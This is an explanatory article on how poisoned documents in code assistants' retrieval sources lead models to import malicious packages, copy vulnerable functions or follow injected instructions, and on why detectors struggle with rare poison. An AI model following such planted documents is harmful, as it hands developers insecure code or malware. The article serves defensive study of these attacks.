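# Defending code assistants against poisoned retrieved documents: the limits of detection and where to intervene

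## How does a poisoned document reach the code an assistant writes?

A code assistant is a program that uses a large language model to write or change software on request. Many assistants first fetch related material (library documentation, example functions, other files from the same project, web pages) and pass it to the model with the request. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented code generation, or RACG. It helps with libraries that changed after the model's training and with private code that the training never included. It also gives anyone who can get a document into the search results some influence over the code.

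A poisoned document is one that somebody planted or altered so that code written from it serves an attacker. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Security Threats of Knowledge Base Poisoning in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, studied documents that contain insecure code. Later that year Ye, Su and Qian (2025), in *ImportSnare*, were the first to study documents that steer an assistant towards malicious packages. The obvious defence is to inspect documents before the model receives them. How well that can work depends on how many documents there are, how few are poisoned and what the poison looks like. Following a single request makes this easier to see.

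### One request, from index to installation

Suppose a developer asks for Python code that draws monthly rainfall as a line chart. The usual library for this is matplotlib, but an otherwise competent tutorial on the web uses examples that import a package named matplotlib_safe. Ye and colleagues invented that name for their experiments.

The tutorial enters the system at ingestion, long before the request, when whoever runs the assistant collects and indexes documents. These documents often come from public code repositories, and Lin and colleagues point out that almost anyone can add to a public repository. Indexing usually involves splitting documents into fragments. Ye and colleagues, for example, use segments of 1,024 tokens, where a token is a word or a piece of one. A person or program that inspects a fragment may no longer have the page's author, date or surrounding text. Let C stand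 for the resulting knowledge base and N for the number of documents in it.

When the request q arrives, a retriever ranks the documents in C by relevance. Some retrievers count the words a document shares with the request; *BM25*, the standard formula of this kind, is among the methods in *Do Not Treat Code as Natural Language* (2026). Others use a neural network to turn the request and each document into long lists of numbers, called embeddings, and pick the documents whose embeddings are closest to the request's. *CodePoisonRAG* (Gadey, Marey and Dmitrienko, 2026) used embeddings of 1,024 numbers and measured closeness by the angle between them. Both kinds of retriever score only relevance, so a tutorial on line charts that imports matplotlib_safe can still rank highly for a request about line charts.

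Some systems add a re-ranking step. The retriever returns a large set of candidates, a slower model scores each one together with the request, and the system forwards only the k highest-scoring documents. The number k is the retrieval depth. Ye and colleagues set it to 10 by default, which they describe as common, while Gadey and colleagues forwarded three documents. Let m be the number of poisoned documents among the k.

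The fraction m/k differs from the poisoning ratio, which is the poisoned share of the whole of C. Gadey and colleagues added 85 poisoned entries to 12,053 clean ones, a poisoning ratio of 0.7%. But if one of those 85 is among the three retrieved documents, a third of the documents the model receives are poisoned.

The assistant next combines the request, the retrieved documents and its own standing instructions into one prompt. In the notation of Gadey and colleagues, the output is y = LLM(q, E), where E is the set of k retrieved documents. Even if the search retrieves a poisoned document, the attack can still fail because the model may ignore the document or write something safer. The attack succeeds only if E contains the poisoned document and y contains what the attacker wanted, which is how Gadey and colleagues count success. Ye and colleagues count a success only when the malicious name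 appears in an import statement, so a mention in a comment does not count.

The developer may then review the code, or may skip review entirely. Ye and colleagues assume that the developer looks at the code but not at the ten documents behind it, because most chat interfaces do not display detailed sources by default. When the developer runs the code, Python stops with an error about a missing module. The developer installs matplotlib_safe to clear the error, and the attacker's program then runs on the developer's machine.

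A person may do much less in this sequence when the assistant is an agent, meaning that it carries out several steps by itself. Cursor says its agent edits files and runs terminal commands. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, needs permission to run shell commands, except for a set of read-only ones. But according to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, sessions on several of its paid plans start in an automatic mode, in which a classifier decides most permission requests instead of the user. The agent may write the import line and run the installation before a person has looked at either.

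### What the attacker can do

The attacker has similar powers in all three studies. The attacker can publish a page, a repository, or an entry in a public dataset, and in Ye and colleagues' study also a package in a public registry. The attacker cannot tamper with the model, and Ye and colleagues state that the attacker cannot delete or modify documents already in the knowledge base. So the legitimate matplotlib pages stay in C and compete with the planted one for the k places.

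The studies differ in how much the attacker knows about future requests. Lin and colleagues test two cases. When the programming intent is exposed, for instance because a project publishes its requirements, the attacker plants examples to match it. When the intent is hidden, the attacker plants examples that cover common programming tasks. Ye and colleagues assume an intermediate case, in which the attacker has large samples of the questions programmers ask but not the victim's own. The attacker in Gadey and colleagues' study anticipates the task without knowing its wording, may plant at most one document per task, and cannot query the victim's system.

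These powers are modest, which makes the threat model credible, but it leaves out some attacks. For example, an attacker who steals a maintainer's account could alter an official documentation page, and no clean copy would then compete with the altered one.

### What the poison looks like

A defender could meet three kinds of payload, and they leave different traces.

A package recommendation, such as the matplotlib_safe tutorial, consists of an import line and perhaps a comment in favour of the package. Both are common in honest documentation. An unfamiliar variant of a familiar name is not proof of malice either, since psycopg2-binary is a legitimate build of the psycopg2 database driver. The recommendation is malicious because of something about the package that the document does not reveal. Ye and colleagues note that an attacker can plant the documents first and upload the package afterwards,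 in which case someone who looks up the name at ingestion finds no package to examine.

A poisoned document can also contain working code with a security weakness. The code compiles and does what the document's title describes, but it lacks a check. Lin and colleagues give the example of *gets*, a C function that reads a line of input with no limit on its length. An assistant that retrieves code containing *gets* may well use it too. In other cases no single line looks wrong. Gadey and colleagues describe weaknesses as a path from a source, where untrusted data enters the program, to a sink, an operation such as a database query or file access that is dangerous to perform on such data. An inspector has to trace the path to see that nothing along it makes the data safe. The poisoned entries of Gadey and colleagues also carry comments that describe the code as secure, so a reader who relies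 on the comments will wrongly conclude that it is.

Another difficulty is that so much weak code is unintentional. Gadey and colleagues cite a study in which 62.07% of the C programs that language models generated from neutral prompts were vulnerable. Finding a weakness in an example therefore doesn't show that somebody planted it, although a defender who only wants safe code may not care.

The remaining payload, usually called *prompt injection*, is an instruction in a retrieved page for the assistant to do something the user did not ask for. It works because models do not reliably separate the user's instructions from those inside a document. OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, a documentation page for its coding agent Codex, lists prompt injection among the risks of going online, alongside the inclusion of malware or vulnerabilities. In principle, an injected instruction is the easiest of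 these payloads to recognise, since a page about line charts has little reason to contain instructions for a language model. Such instructions are not a certain sign of an attack, though, because projects now keep instruction files for agents, with test commands and house conventions in them.

Real documents can mix these. The poison in *ImportSnare* is a package recommendation accompanied by odd character strings that raise the document's rank. *ImportSnare* concedes that the persuasive part resembles prompt injection. A detector that catches this attack by its odd strings may miss a poisoned package recommendation that lacks them.

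### A fixed index or a live search

All three studies use a fixed knowledge base. Its operator knows N, can examine every document once at ingestion, and can rescan the collection later with a better detector. Current products only partly match this setup.

Retrieval can now continue throughout a task, as it does in Microsoft's editor VS Code. According to VS Code's *Understand context in AI agents*, the editor builds a new prompt for each call to the model from the user's message, the conversation so far, files and web content the user attaches, and the results of file reads, terminal commands and searches. One search can lead the agent to a file, which then shapes the next prompt. The set E therefore keeps changing during the task, and no one chooses k anymore.

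VS Code's *How Copilot understands your workspace* says that GitHub's assistant Copilot searches for code by meaning, using a semantic index, and for exact text or patterns, using *grep*, which needs no index. Every match from a text search enters the model's context, even if the agent never opens the file. Copilot can also search other GitHub repositories, for example to look up how an upstream library works, so it can retrieve code written by strangers. Ye and colleagues report a case in which manipulated reference documentation led Copilot in VS Code to suggest a malicious package.

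Vendors disagree about whether a semantic index is worth having. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent works faster with semantic code search* (2026) announced in March that the company's agent had gained one, and reported that tasks finished in 2% less time at the same quality. Tech Dev Notes' *Cursor Docs* (2026), a log of changes to Cursor's documentation, shows that semantic search was removed from the agent's listed capabilities around 8 July. When a user, Alphayellowcat, asked about the change on Cursor's forum in *What do you think about Cursor removing the codebase indexing settings?*, staff replied that models had become so good with *grep* that the embedding index no longer helped much. Cursor's *Search* now lists a fast exact-match engine and a helper agent that searches widely and returns a summary. Defenders can therefore apply the results of experiments with embedding retrievers more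 directly to Copilot's semantic search than to Cursor's project search.

The web is the source least like a fixed knowledge base. Claude Code's search tool returns titles and addresses, and a second tool downloads the page. A small, fast model then extracts an answer from the page, and for most fetches the main model receives only that answer. So a scanner placed just before the main model would usually examine a paraphrase, which could keep a package name but drop the odd character strings around it. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before it fetches from an unfamiliar site, but it doesn't ask about documentation domains on Anthropic's approved list.

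Codex falls somewhere between searching an index and searching the live web. By default, it searches a cache of web results that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to arbitrary live pages, though OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. *Indexed Web Search* (2026) describes a newer mode, added in June, that sends live queries but opens only pages whose addresses OpenAI's servers approve. The cached mode has an ingestion step, but users can't control it because OpenAI runs it.

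With a fully live search, the assistant's operator has no ingestion step to guard and can first inspect a page only in the middle of a task. The poisoning ratio is also no longer meaningful, because nobody can count the N documents on the web. The numbers k and m are still meaningful for any single prompt.

### Where a defence can act

Each step of the route gives a defender something to examine or change.

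| Point | What the defender has to work with |
|---|---|
| Ingestion | The source and text of each document, before it enters C |
| Search | The sites and files within reach, and the scoring by retriever and re-ranker |
| After the search | The k retrieved documents, before the model receives them |
| Prompt assembly | The order and labelling of the documents, and any security guidance beside them |
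| Generation | The model's training, and the way it combines the k documents |
| Finished code | The imported names, and the path of untrusted data through the program |
| Installation | The package itself, its publisher and its history |
| Execution | The files, passwords and network connections that the running code can reach |

Code assistants already include some of these controls. Claude Code users can allow or block web domains. Codex cloud blocks internet access while the agent works unless the user enables it, but the setup scripts that run beforehand have full access.

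### Measuring a detector

Several of these points require a detector, a program that gives each document a suspicion score and flags those above a threshold. For example, we could run a hypothetical detector at two thresholds on Gadey and colleagues' collection of 85 poisoned and 12,053 clean entries.

| Threshold | Poisoned, flagged | Poisoned, missed | Clean, flagged | Clean, passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
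| Higher | 68 | 17 | 603 | 11,450 |
| Lower | 77 | 8 | 1,808 | 10,245 |

The detection rate, or recall, is the share of poisoned items that the detector flags. At the higher threshold it is 68/85, or 80%, so the miss rate is 20%. The false-positive rate is the share of clean items that the detector flags, which at the same threshold is 603/12,053, or 5%. Lowering the threshold raises the detection rate to 91% and the false-positive rate to 15%. Each row is an *operating point*, a threshold with its miss rate and false-positive rate.

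Papers often report a single figure instead, the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the detector scores a random poisoned item as more suspicious than a random clean one. The collection contains a little over a million pairs of one poisoned and one clean entry (85 × 12,053). If the poisoned entry has the higher score in about 953,000 of them, the AUROC is 0.93. Random scores would give about 0.5. The calculation doesn't use a threshold, so two detectors with an AUROC of 0.93 can miss very different numbers of poisoned documents at a false-positive rate of 1%.

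## How few poisoned documents are enough, and why are few hard to find?

One poisoned document can be enough if the attacker has guessed roughly what the developer will ask for, but without that guess the attacker may need thousands. Both results come from an experiment by Lin and colleagues. Gadey and colleagues later used the same dataset.

### One insecure example among twelve thousand

The dataset contains real vulnerabilities and their fixes. Lin and colleagues took 12,053 functions from it, written in C, C++, Java and Python. Each function had a secure and a vulnerable version, and they put all the secure versions into the knowledge base. They used the comment describing each function as the developer's request, and a language model wrote any missing comments. For each request, the simulated attacker added the vulnerable functions that best matched it, choosing them with a different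 embedding model from the one in the system under attack. The retriever then passed a single example to the code-writing model, and another language model judged whether the output was vulnerable.

The table shows the share of outputs that the judge considered vulnerable when the attacker had planted no examples, one, or nine.

| Retriever | Model | None | One | Nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | GPT-4o | 26% | 42% | 47% |
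| Embedding | Llama 3 8B | 18% | 34% | 37% |
| Embedding | CodeLlama 13B | 29% | 48% | 53% |
| Embedding | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 25% | 44% | 50% |
| BM25 | GPT-4o | 27% | 30% | 33% |
| BM25 | Llama 3 8B | 22% | 28% | 33% |
| BM25 | CodeLlama 13B | 27% | 33% | 37% |
| BM25 | DeepSeek-Coder-V2 16B | 28% | 33% | 35% |

A single poisoned example raised the share of vulnerable outputs by 19 percentage points with CodeLlama, from 29% to 48%, and by 16 points with GPT-4o. The paper's headline claim that one example can compromise up to 48% of the generated code therefore includes CodeLlama outputs that were vulnerable without poisoning.

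However, those 19 points understate the planted function's effect when the model receives it. The embedding retriever picked it for only 38% of requests, and for the rest the model worked from a secure function. If the whole rise comes from that 38%, the planted function turned a secure output into a vulnerable one about half the times it was retrieved (0.19/0.38). A separate breakdown covers only requests that retrieved vulnerable code. Across ten of the most dangerous types of weakness, the average share of vulnerable outputs ranged from 36% for unrestricted file uploads to 79% for cross-site request forgery, in which a malicious page makes a logged-in user's browser send a request.

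BM25, which ranks by shared words, picked the planted function for only 5% of requests. Lin and colleagues attribute this to the attacker choosing examples by embedding similarity, which BM25 does not measure. Keyword search is still not an easy defence, since BM25 retrieved little poison largely because it retrieved little that was relevant. It ranked the matching function first only 14% of the time, against 79% for the embedding retriever, and the code that the models wrote from its results bore little resemblance to the reference solutions.

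With nine planted examples, BM25 retrieved a vulnerable one for 7% of requests, yet Llama 3's rate of vulnerable outputs rose by 11 points and CodeLlama's by 10. The model received one example per request, so a planted function could not have affected the other 93%, and several points of the rise must have another source. Errors by the judge may be the cause, since its accuracy in manual checks ranged from 72% for C++ to 84% for Python. Whatever the cause, differences of three or four points in this study mean little.

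The experiment is therefore weak evidence that putting three retrieved examples in the prompt is more dangerous than putting in one. With five planted examples and the embedding retriever, going from one to three raised the average vulnerable share from 46% to 49%, which the paper reports as a relative increase of 6.5%. With BM25, the share rose from 33% to 34%. It is still plausible that a deeper search lets in more poison, since the vulnerable share of the retrieved examples rose from 41% to 44%.

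In all these results, the attacker knows the request. When Lin and colleagues hid the request from the attacker, poisoning took far more documents. Planting about 2,400 functions across common tasks, equal to 20% of the clean collection, got a vulnerable function into only 9% of retrievals and raised the vulnerable share of CodeLlama's output from 29% to 36%. Reaching 35% of retrievals took 9,642 planted functions, whereas one well-aimed function had reached 38% when the attacker knew the request.

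### One poisoned function per task

In practice, an attacker would rarely know the exact request but could often predict the task, as Gadey and colleagues assume. Their 85 poisoned functions covered ten types of weakness in Java and C. The retriever forwarded three documents for each task, and the poisoned function was always among them, usually alongside clean documents. Qwen 3.5 9B and DeepSeek-Coder-V2 each produced code with the intended weakness in 68 of 85 cases (80%), and Code Llama did so in 79 (93%). Rewording the requests changed little. The retriever still found every poisoned function, and Code Llama reproduced 78 of the 85 weaknesses.

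When Gadey and colleagues replaced the poisoned functions with their clean counterparts, Code Llama still produced the target weakness in 25 cases, or 29%. The poison therefore added 54 cases, or 64 percentage points. Lin and colleagues measured an increase of 19 points with a version of the same model. Much of the difference arises because their planted function reached the model for only 38% of requests, while in the Gadey study it always did. When the 19 points are adjusted for this, the increase is about 50 points, which is fairly close to 64.

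Code Llama reproduced 79 weaknesses with the false comments that describe the code as secure and 77 without them, so a defence that only strips comments from retrieved code would have done little to protect it. The type of weakness mattered more. All three models reproduced unsafe deserialization, which means rebuilding program objects from untrusted data, in only five of ten tasks. Gadey and colleagues suggest that models often replace it with a safer alternative.

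Poison can also affect tasks that the attacker did not anticipate. Of 50 requests from a separate security benchmark, eight retrieved a poisoned function, and six of those eight produced vulnerable code. The 50 requests have no clean baseline, so some of the six outputs might have been vulnerable without the poison.

The exact rate within or around the 80–93% range is uncertain because the study has only five or ten tasks per weakness and the verdicts depend on the judge. On the same Qwen outputs, one judge found the target weakness in 80% and the other found it in all of them. The range uses the stricter judge's 80%, so that figure is more likely to be too low than too high.

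### One document in ten thousand

For malicious packages, Ye and colleagues come closest to measuring a minimum dose. They varied the number of poisoned documents recommending matplotlib_safe, with DeepSeek-v3 writing the code. The attack started to work once poisoned documents exceeded about 3% of the documents that mention matplotlib, or 0.01% of the whole database. The headline success rates came from a larger dose.

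At that larger dose, 0.15% of the database, the assistant imported matplotlib_safe in 68% of test requests with GPT-4o-mini, 27% with DeepSeek-v3, 10% with GPT-4o and 3% with GPT-4-Turbo. Of these models, only GPT-4o-mini matches the abstract's claim of more than 50% for popular libraries such as matplotlib. Some of the other figures rest on very few requests. For the plotting library seaborn, every success rate is a multiple of one fifteenth, which suggests about 15 test questions.

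The experiment also shows that the poisoning ratio is a poor predictor of what the model receives. For the Python packages, poisoned documents made up between 0.02% and 0.21% of the database but took between four and seven of the ten retrieved places on average. For the JavaScript package uuid, they made up 2.81% of the database and took fewer than two places in ten. Poisoned documents that are extremely rare in the index can make up most of a prompt because the attacker concentrates them on one subject and makes them rank well.

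Nor did a larger k dilute it. For matplotlib, the poison took about 72% of the places at a depth of five, 74% at ten and 75% at twenty, and success was 34%, 27% and 35%. (The paper labels the model in this test as GPT-4o-mini, but most of the figures at a depth of ten match those it gives elsewhere for DeepSeek-v3.)

Nearly all the models in these three studies are now old. Lin and colleagues chose theirs from an October 2024 leaderboard, and Code Llama dates from 2023. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the DeepSeek models that Ye and colleagues tested. The exception is Qwen 3.5 9B, a 2026 model small enough that Gadey and colleagues ran it on a laptop. It reproduced the planted weaknesses as often as DeepSeek-Coder-V2 did, so these data give no sign that small models have become less likely to reproduce them. Large current models may behave differently, but it would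 be unwise to extrapolate to them in either direction, because results ranged from 3% to 68% among models of roughly the same period.

### What rarity does to a detector

If a detector checks each retrieved document separately, its recall doesn't depend on how rare poisoned documents are. A detector that flags 90% of poisoned documents has a 90% chance of flagging a given one, however many other documents are retrieved with it. Rarity causes a problem with false alarms, because clean documents greatly outnumber poisoned ones and the detector may flag any of them by mistake. Ye and colleagues attribute the low success of their own detection trial partly to the fact that not all the documents are poisoned, an explanation that needs care when applied to this kind of detector.

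Let f be the false-positive rate per document. A request that retrieves k documents, m of them poisoned, contains k − m clean ones. Each clean document passes with probability 1 − f. If the errors are independent, all of them pass with probability (1 − f)^(k − m), and the chance of at least one false alarm is

1 − (1 − f)^(k − m).

With one poisoned document (m = 1), this gives:

| False-positive rate per document | k = 3 | k = 10 | k = 20 | k = 50 |
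|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | 37% | 62% | 92% |
| 1% | 2% | 9% | 17% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2% | 5% |

If the false-positive rate f is 5% per document, a detector raises a false alarm in more than a third of requests with 10 retrieved documents. With 50 documents, which an agent could easily reach over a long task, it does so in nearly all requests. To keep the chance of a false alarm at 5% with 50 documents, the defender needs to reduce f to about 0.1%. Defenders usually do this by raising the detection threshold, but that lowers recall, and when only one document is poisoned, they have no second chance to catch the attack.

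The formula treats false alarms as independent, which is probably wrong. Pages about the same library resemble each other, so a detector that wrongly flags one may well flag several. Fewer requests then have a false alarm than the formula predicts, but each affected request loses more documents. The expected number of clean documents flagged is f(k − m) either way, or about 2.5 per request at a false-alarm rate of 5% and a depth of 50. If the system quietly drops a flagged page and has nine others like it, the developer may never notice, but if it stops to ask for approval, the developer will soon start approving everything.

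The other difficulty is that most alarms will be false. Imagine a detector with 90% recall and a false-positive rate of 1%, better than the hypothetical one described earlier, and let one retrieved document in 1,000 be poisoned. Out of 100,000 retrieved documents, 100 are poisoned and the detector flags 90 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 1,089 flags are right, or about 8%. In general, if r is the recall and p the poisoned share of the documents examined, the share of flags that are right is

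pr / (pr + (1 − p)f).

For half of the flags to be right in this example, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%.

The right value for p depends on where the detector runs. At ingestion, p is the poisoning ratio. If an attacker planted one function in Lin and colleagues' collection and we scanned the collection with this detector, we would flag about 121 clean functions and have a 90% chance of flagging the planted one. After the search, p is the poisoned share of everything retrieved across all users' requests. That share can be high for questions about matplotlib and zero for everything else.

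The defender can use this unevenness, because several flags in the same request are stronger evidence than one. Suppose an attack affects one request in 1,000 and takes seven of the ten places, about what Ye and colleagues achieved for matplotlib. If the defender treats each flag separately, about 6% of flags are right. The defender could instead raise an alarm only when the same detector flags at least three documents in one request. If the detector's errors are independent, about one clean request in 8,800 triggers an alarm, while almost every attacked request does. About 90% of the alarms are then right.

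The same rule would miss a lone poisoned document more than 99% of the time, because it would catch the attack only if the detector also flagged two clean documents by mistake.

Removing every poisoned document does get harder when there are more of them. With 90% recall, the chance of flagging all seven is 48%, and the model may follow any that remain. When several documents are flagged, it is usually better to distrust the whole set of results than to delete the flagged ones and carry on.

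### Detectors that compare documents with each other

Several published defences look for documents that resemble each other too closely, on the assumption that an attacker will plant several for the same question. They were designed for question answering, where a typical attack plants a handful of passages that all support the same false answer.

*TrustRAG* (2025) describes one of the simplest filters. Its first stage converts each retrieved document into an embedding and sorts the documents into two groups with K-means, a standard clustering method. K-means starts with two provisional centres, assigns each document to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its group, and repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. The filter then checks for a suspiciously dense group. Passages from one attacker tend to form a dense group because the attacker generates them all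 in the same way and tunes them to match the same question.

A single poisoned document cannot form a dense group by itself. *TrustRAG* deliberately keeps a group that contains one malicious document among clean ones, since removing the group would discard good material. This is a sensible way to limit false alarms, but it lets a lone poisoned document through the first stage. A later stage compares the retrieved material with the model's own knowledge.

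*SeCon-RAG* (2025) applies a similar filter to the potentially poisoned collection before the final selection of documents. It forms more than two clusters and removes documents that lie too close to the centre of their cluster. This again relies on the assumption that poisoned documents aimed at one question have similar phrasing or follow a template. The filter would be awkward to apply to software documentation, where honest documents are often near-copies too, such as successive versions of a manual page or the same snippet pasted into many repositories.

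*Rescuing the Unpoisoned* (Kim, Lee and Koo, 2025) describes a more elaborate filter, RAGDefender, which first estimates how many retrieved passages are poisoned and then decides which ones. It takes little compute because it needs no extra calls to a language model. If a request retrieved ten documents, seven of them near-identical planted tutorials, RAGDefender would proceed as follows.

1. It merges the most similar documents step by step until two clusters remain, here of seven and three.
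2. It finds the most distinctive terms in the retrieved set, using a score that rewards words frequent in a passage and rare across the set. It then counts the documents that contain more than half of these terms.
3. If the count is more than half of the retrieved documents, it takes the larger cluster's size as the number of poisoned ones. Otherwise it takes the smaller cluster's. In this example the seven tutorials share the key terms, and the estimate is seven.
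4. It ranks all 45 possible pairs of documents by similarity and keeps the top 21, because seven documents form 21 pairs.
5. It removes the seven documents that appear most often, and with the greatest similarity, in those pairs.

For questions that require facts from several passages, Kim and colleagues replace the first three steps and keep the last two. The filter instead computes each passage's mean and median similarity to the others and counts the passages for which both are above the level of the whole set.

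This works well when many of the retrieved passages are poisoned. In a question-answering test with four poisoned passages for every clean one, RAGDefender cut the attack success rate against Google's Gemini from 89% to 2%. Discern-and-Answer, an earlier defence that looks for contradictions between passages, left it at 24%.

The same rules can fail badly when only one of the ten documents is poisoned. The smaller of the two clusters always has at least one member, so the clustering version never estimates zero and removes something even from a clean set. If it correctly estimates one, step 4 keeps only the most similar pair. A lone poisoned tutorial has no near-copy among the results, so that pair probably consists of two clean pages, and the filter removes one of them. If the poison is an altered copy of a real function and the search also retrieves the original, those two may be the most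 similar pair. They then have equal scores, so the rule cannot separate them.

The worst case arises when most of the documents share the key terms, as nine honest tutorials on one library might. The filter then estimates that nine documents are poisoned and keeps the 36 most similar pairs. If the one poisoned document is the least similar to the others, the nine pairs the filter drops are exactly those that contain it. The remaining pairs contain only honest tutorials, so the filter removes all nine tutorials and forwards the poisoned document. These outcomes follow from the published equations, not from measurements, but they show how much the method depends on there being several poisoned documents.

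TRACE, the detector presented in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), looks for an answer that several documents push the model towards, rather than comparing the documents' overall similarity. In its first phase, it calculates how strongly a small change to each token in the retrieved documents would alter the probability that the model begins its reply with "Yes, the answer is:". It measures this influence as the size of the gradient of the log-probability with respect to the token's embedding. TRACE ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, keeps the five most influential remaining tokens in each document, and joins neighbouring ones into phrases. A phrase becomes a candidate if it occurs in enough of the documents (four out of five in the setting that the paper calls balanced), even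 if it is influential in only one of them.

In the second phase, TRACE checks each candidate phrase by repeating the calculation with that phrase in place of the fixed opening, to measure which tokens make the model more or less likely to produce it. If a token from the candidate is among the three most influential in at least three documents, TRACE flags the whole retrieved set. The flag often also reveals the attacker's intended answer, which helps investigators. But calculating gradients requires the model's weights, so a company that uses a closed model through an API can't run TRACE on it.

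In the main tests, the attacker wrote five poisoned documents for each question and the retriever returned five documents, so TRACE had plenty of repetition to detect. TRACE flagged 88% of attacked retrievals and 13% of clean ones at its balanced setting, averaged over three small models and three question-answering datasets. If one request in 1,000 were under attack, fewer than 1% of the retrievals it flagged would be attacked ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this base-rate problem and recommend TRACE as a first screen before a closer check.

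False alarms become much more common at greater retrieval depth. With the same thresholds and five poisoned documents, TRACE flagged 58% of clean sets at a depth of 10 and 85% at a depth of 20. A harmless phrase has more chances to recur in a larger set, so a fixed requirement of four occurrences becomes easy to meet. Chen and colleagues note that the thresholds need recalibrating for each depth.

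TRACE can also wrongly flag clean documents that agree because they are correct, and such agreement would be common in code. Chen and colleagues assembled 17 clean sets in which at least three passages supported the correct answer, and TRACE wrongly flagged 39% of them. A request for a line chart in Python, for example, would retrieve many pages that import matplotlib. The name need not appear in the request, and it would recur in almost every document because it is the right answer. TRACE cannot distinguish this agreement from agreement among poisoned documents. The experiments did not include code, so the rate of false flags in a code assistant is unknown.

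### Is sparse poison also weak poison?

TRACE does poorly when few documents are poisoned. With one poisoned document and four clean ones, it flagged 10% of attacked requests at the balanced setting, a lower rate than the 13% of clean requests it flagged by mistake. Looser thresholds raised detection of attacked requests to 68%, but the alarm identified the attacker's answer in fewer than 8% of cases. Since one document can't create repetition by itself, most of these alarms probably came from words that the documents happened to share.

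Chen and colleagues reply that an attacker who gets fewer poisoned documents into the prompt also has less influence on the answer, so poison sparse enough to escape TRACE should do less damage. The paper doesn't test this claim, because it reports detection rates for the diluted sets but no attack success rates. The argument is reasonable for factual questions. If four passages give the correct capital of a country and one gives a false one, the model should follow the majority.

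The argument has some support for package recommendations, where clean tutorials also contradict the poison by importing the real library. Ye and colleagues compared two kinds of poisoned document that made the same recommendation but ranked differently in the search. For matplotlib_safe, the attack succeeded against GPT-4o-mini 19% of the time when about three of the ten retrieved documents were poisoned and 39% when almost five were. For seaborn_safe, the success rate rose from 13% to 33% as the number of poisoned documents went from about two to six. For the scientific library scipy, it fell from 29% to 18% with about one more poisoned document, though on few questions. Overall, an attacker promoting a package seems to succeed less often after planting fewer documents. But success rates of 13% and 19% with two or three poisoned documents still matter, because each success can install malware.

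One poisoned document can be enough to make a code assistant write insecure code. Gadey and colleagues planted a single function per task and passed it to the model with two other documents. The weakness they wanted appeared in 80% to 93% of outputs, compared with 29% for Code Llama without poisoning. Lin and colleagues found that increasing the number of planted functions from one to nine raised the share of GPT-4o's outputs that were vulnerable only from 42% to 47%. Their system passed just one example to the model, so the extra functions could do little more than raise the chance that a poisoned one was retrieved.

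The likely reason is that clean code examples don't outweigh a poisoned one just by being more numerous. A clean function that parses a date doesn't contradict a poisoned one that opens a file. If the request is to open a file, the poisoned function is the most useful example in the prompt, and the model adapts it. Even a secure function for the same task doesn't state that the other version is wrong, so the model would have to detect the missing check by itself. Chen and colleagues say they have not validated TRACE for isolated single-document poisoning.

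## What happened when detectors were tried on code assistants?

TRACE and the clustering filters look for repetition, and their designers tested them on question answering. Ye and colleagues tested a simpler method on code. Since nobody had validated a defence against their malicious-package attack, they asked a language model, DeepSeek-v3, to check the retrieved documents, the complete prompt and the assistant's response for harmful code or suspicious libraries.

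When DeepSeek-v3 inspected the retrieved documents, it had to read all of them and had a low success rate, which Ye and colleagues attribute to some of the documents not being poisoned. Inspecting the complete prompt worked better but scaled just as badly. Inspecting the response took little computation but was less accurate. Ye and colleagues show these results in a chart, without giving values in the text, and conclude that detection by language model takes too much computation and succeeds too rarely.

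### Were the poisoned documents too rare?

Ye and colleagues tested 21 malicious package names. At their default dose, an average of 5.5 of the ten documents the assistant retrieved were poisoned, so DeepSeek-v3 typically had five or six to find. The average for each name ranged from 1.7 to 9.4. It was above five for 14 of the names and below three only for the four JavaScript names.

Whether the clean documents could have lowered the success rate depends on what the rate counts. Ye and colleagues call it the "cumulative detection success rate" and do not define it. Suppose a detector flags 40% of poisoned documents and never flags a clean one. Its score could be any of these:

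| What the rate counts | 2 of 10 poisoned | 5 of 10 poisoned | 7 of 10 poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of poisoned documents flagged | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of all retrieved documents flagged | 8% | 20% | 28% |
| Share of requests with at least one flag | 64% | 92% | 97% |

If the detection rate is the share of poisoned documents flagged, it is ordinary recall, and clean documents don't affect it. If it is the share of requests with at least one flag, it rises with the number of poisoned documents, but it can still be close to 100% when only some of the retrieved documents are poisoned. The explanation fits best if the rate is the share of all retrieved documents that are flagged. Correctly passing clean documents would then lower a detector's score, so even a perfect detector would score only 55% on average, and 17% for the JavaScript package uuid.

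So either the way Ye and colleagues counted partly explains the low rate, or DeepSeek-v3 failed to recognise many of the poisoned documents it read. The rate doesn't seem to be recall, since they call success low "even when disregarding recall rate considerations", but they don't say what it measures.

The bottom row of the table assumes that the detector's misses are independent, which overstates its performance here. The poisoned documents for one package recommend the same name in much the same way, so a detector that misses one will probably miss the others. In the extreme case, it flags all of them or none, and the share of requests with a flag falls back to 40%.

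Inspecting the complete prompt may also have worked better because of how results were counted. A prompt receives one verdict, and one suspicious document is enough to justify flagging it. If Ye and colleagues scored documents individually and prompts as wholes, the two rates aren't directly comparable. But the complete prompt also gives a detector more information. The detector can see that some documents import matplotlib while others import matplotlib_safe, and that the user never asked for a special version. The trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from this extra information.

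### What a response can reveal

Checking responses has a different problem, because they often contain nothing to detect. Not counting the small model they used to prepare the attack, Ye and colleagues report 126 success rates, one for each combination of package name and target model. Only 12 are above 50%, so in the other 114 combinations at least half of the responses did not import the malicious package.

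If the trial counted every attacked request as something to find, this limits the score for responses. For matplotlib_safe, an inspector that caught every malicious import would score about 27% if DeepSeek-v3 had written the code and 68% if GPT-4o-mini had. Ye and colleagues do not name the model that wrote the responses in the trial. These limits are approximate, because a response can mention the package in a comment without importing it, and an inspector might notice the comment. Some responses did contain comments saying that they used a library because it was safer.

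For a defender who only cares about harm, a response without the malicious import is a good outcome, not a missed detection. A fair test would measure how often the detector flags responses that import the package and how often it flags clean ones.

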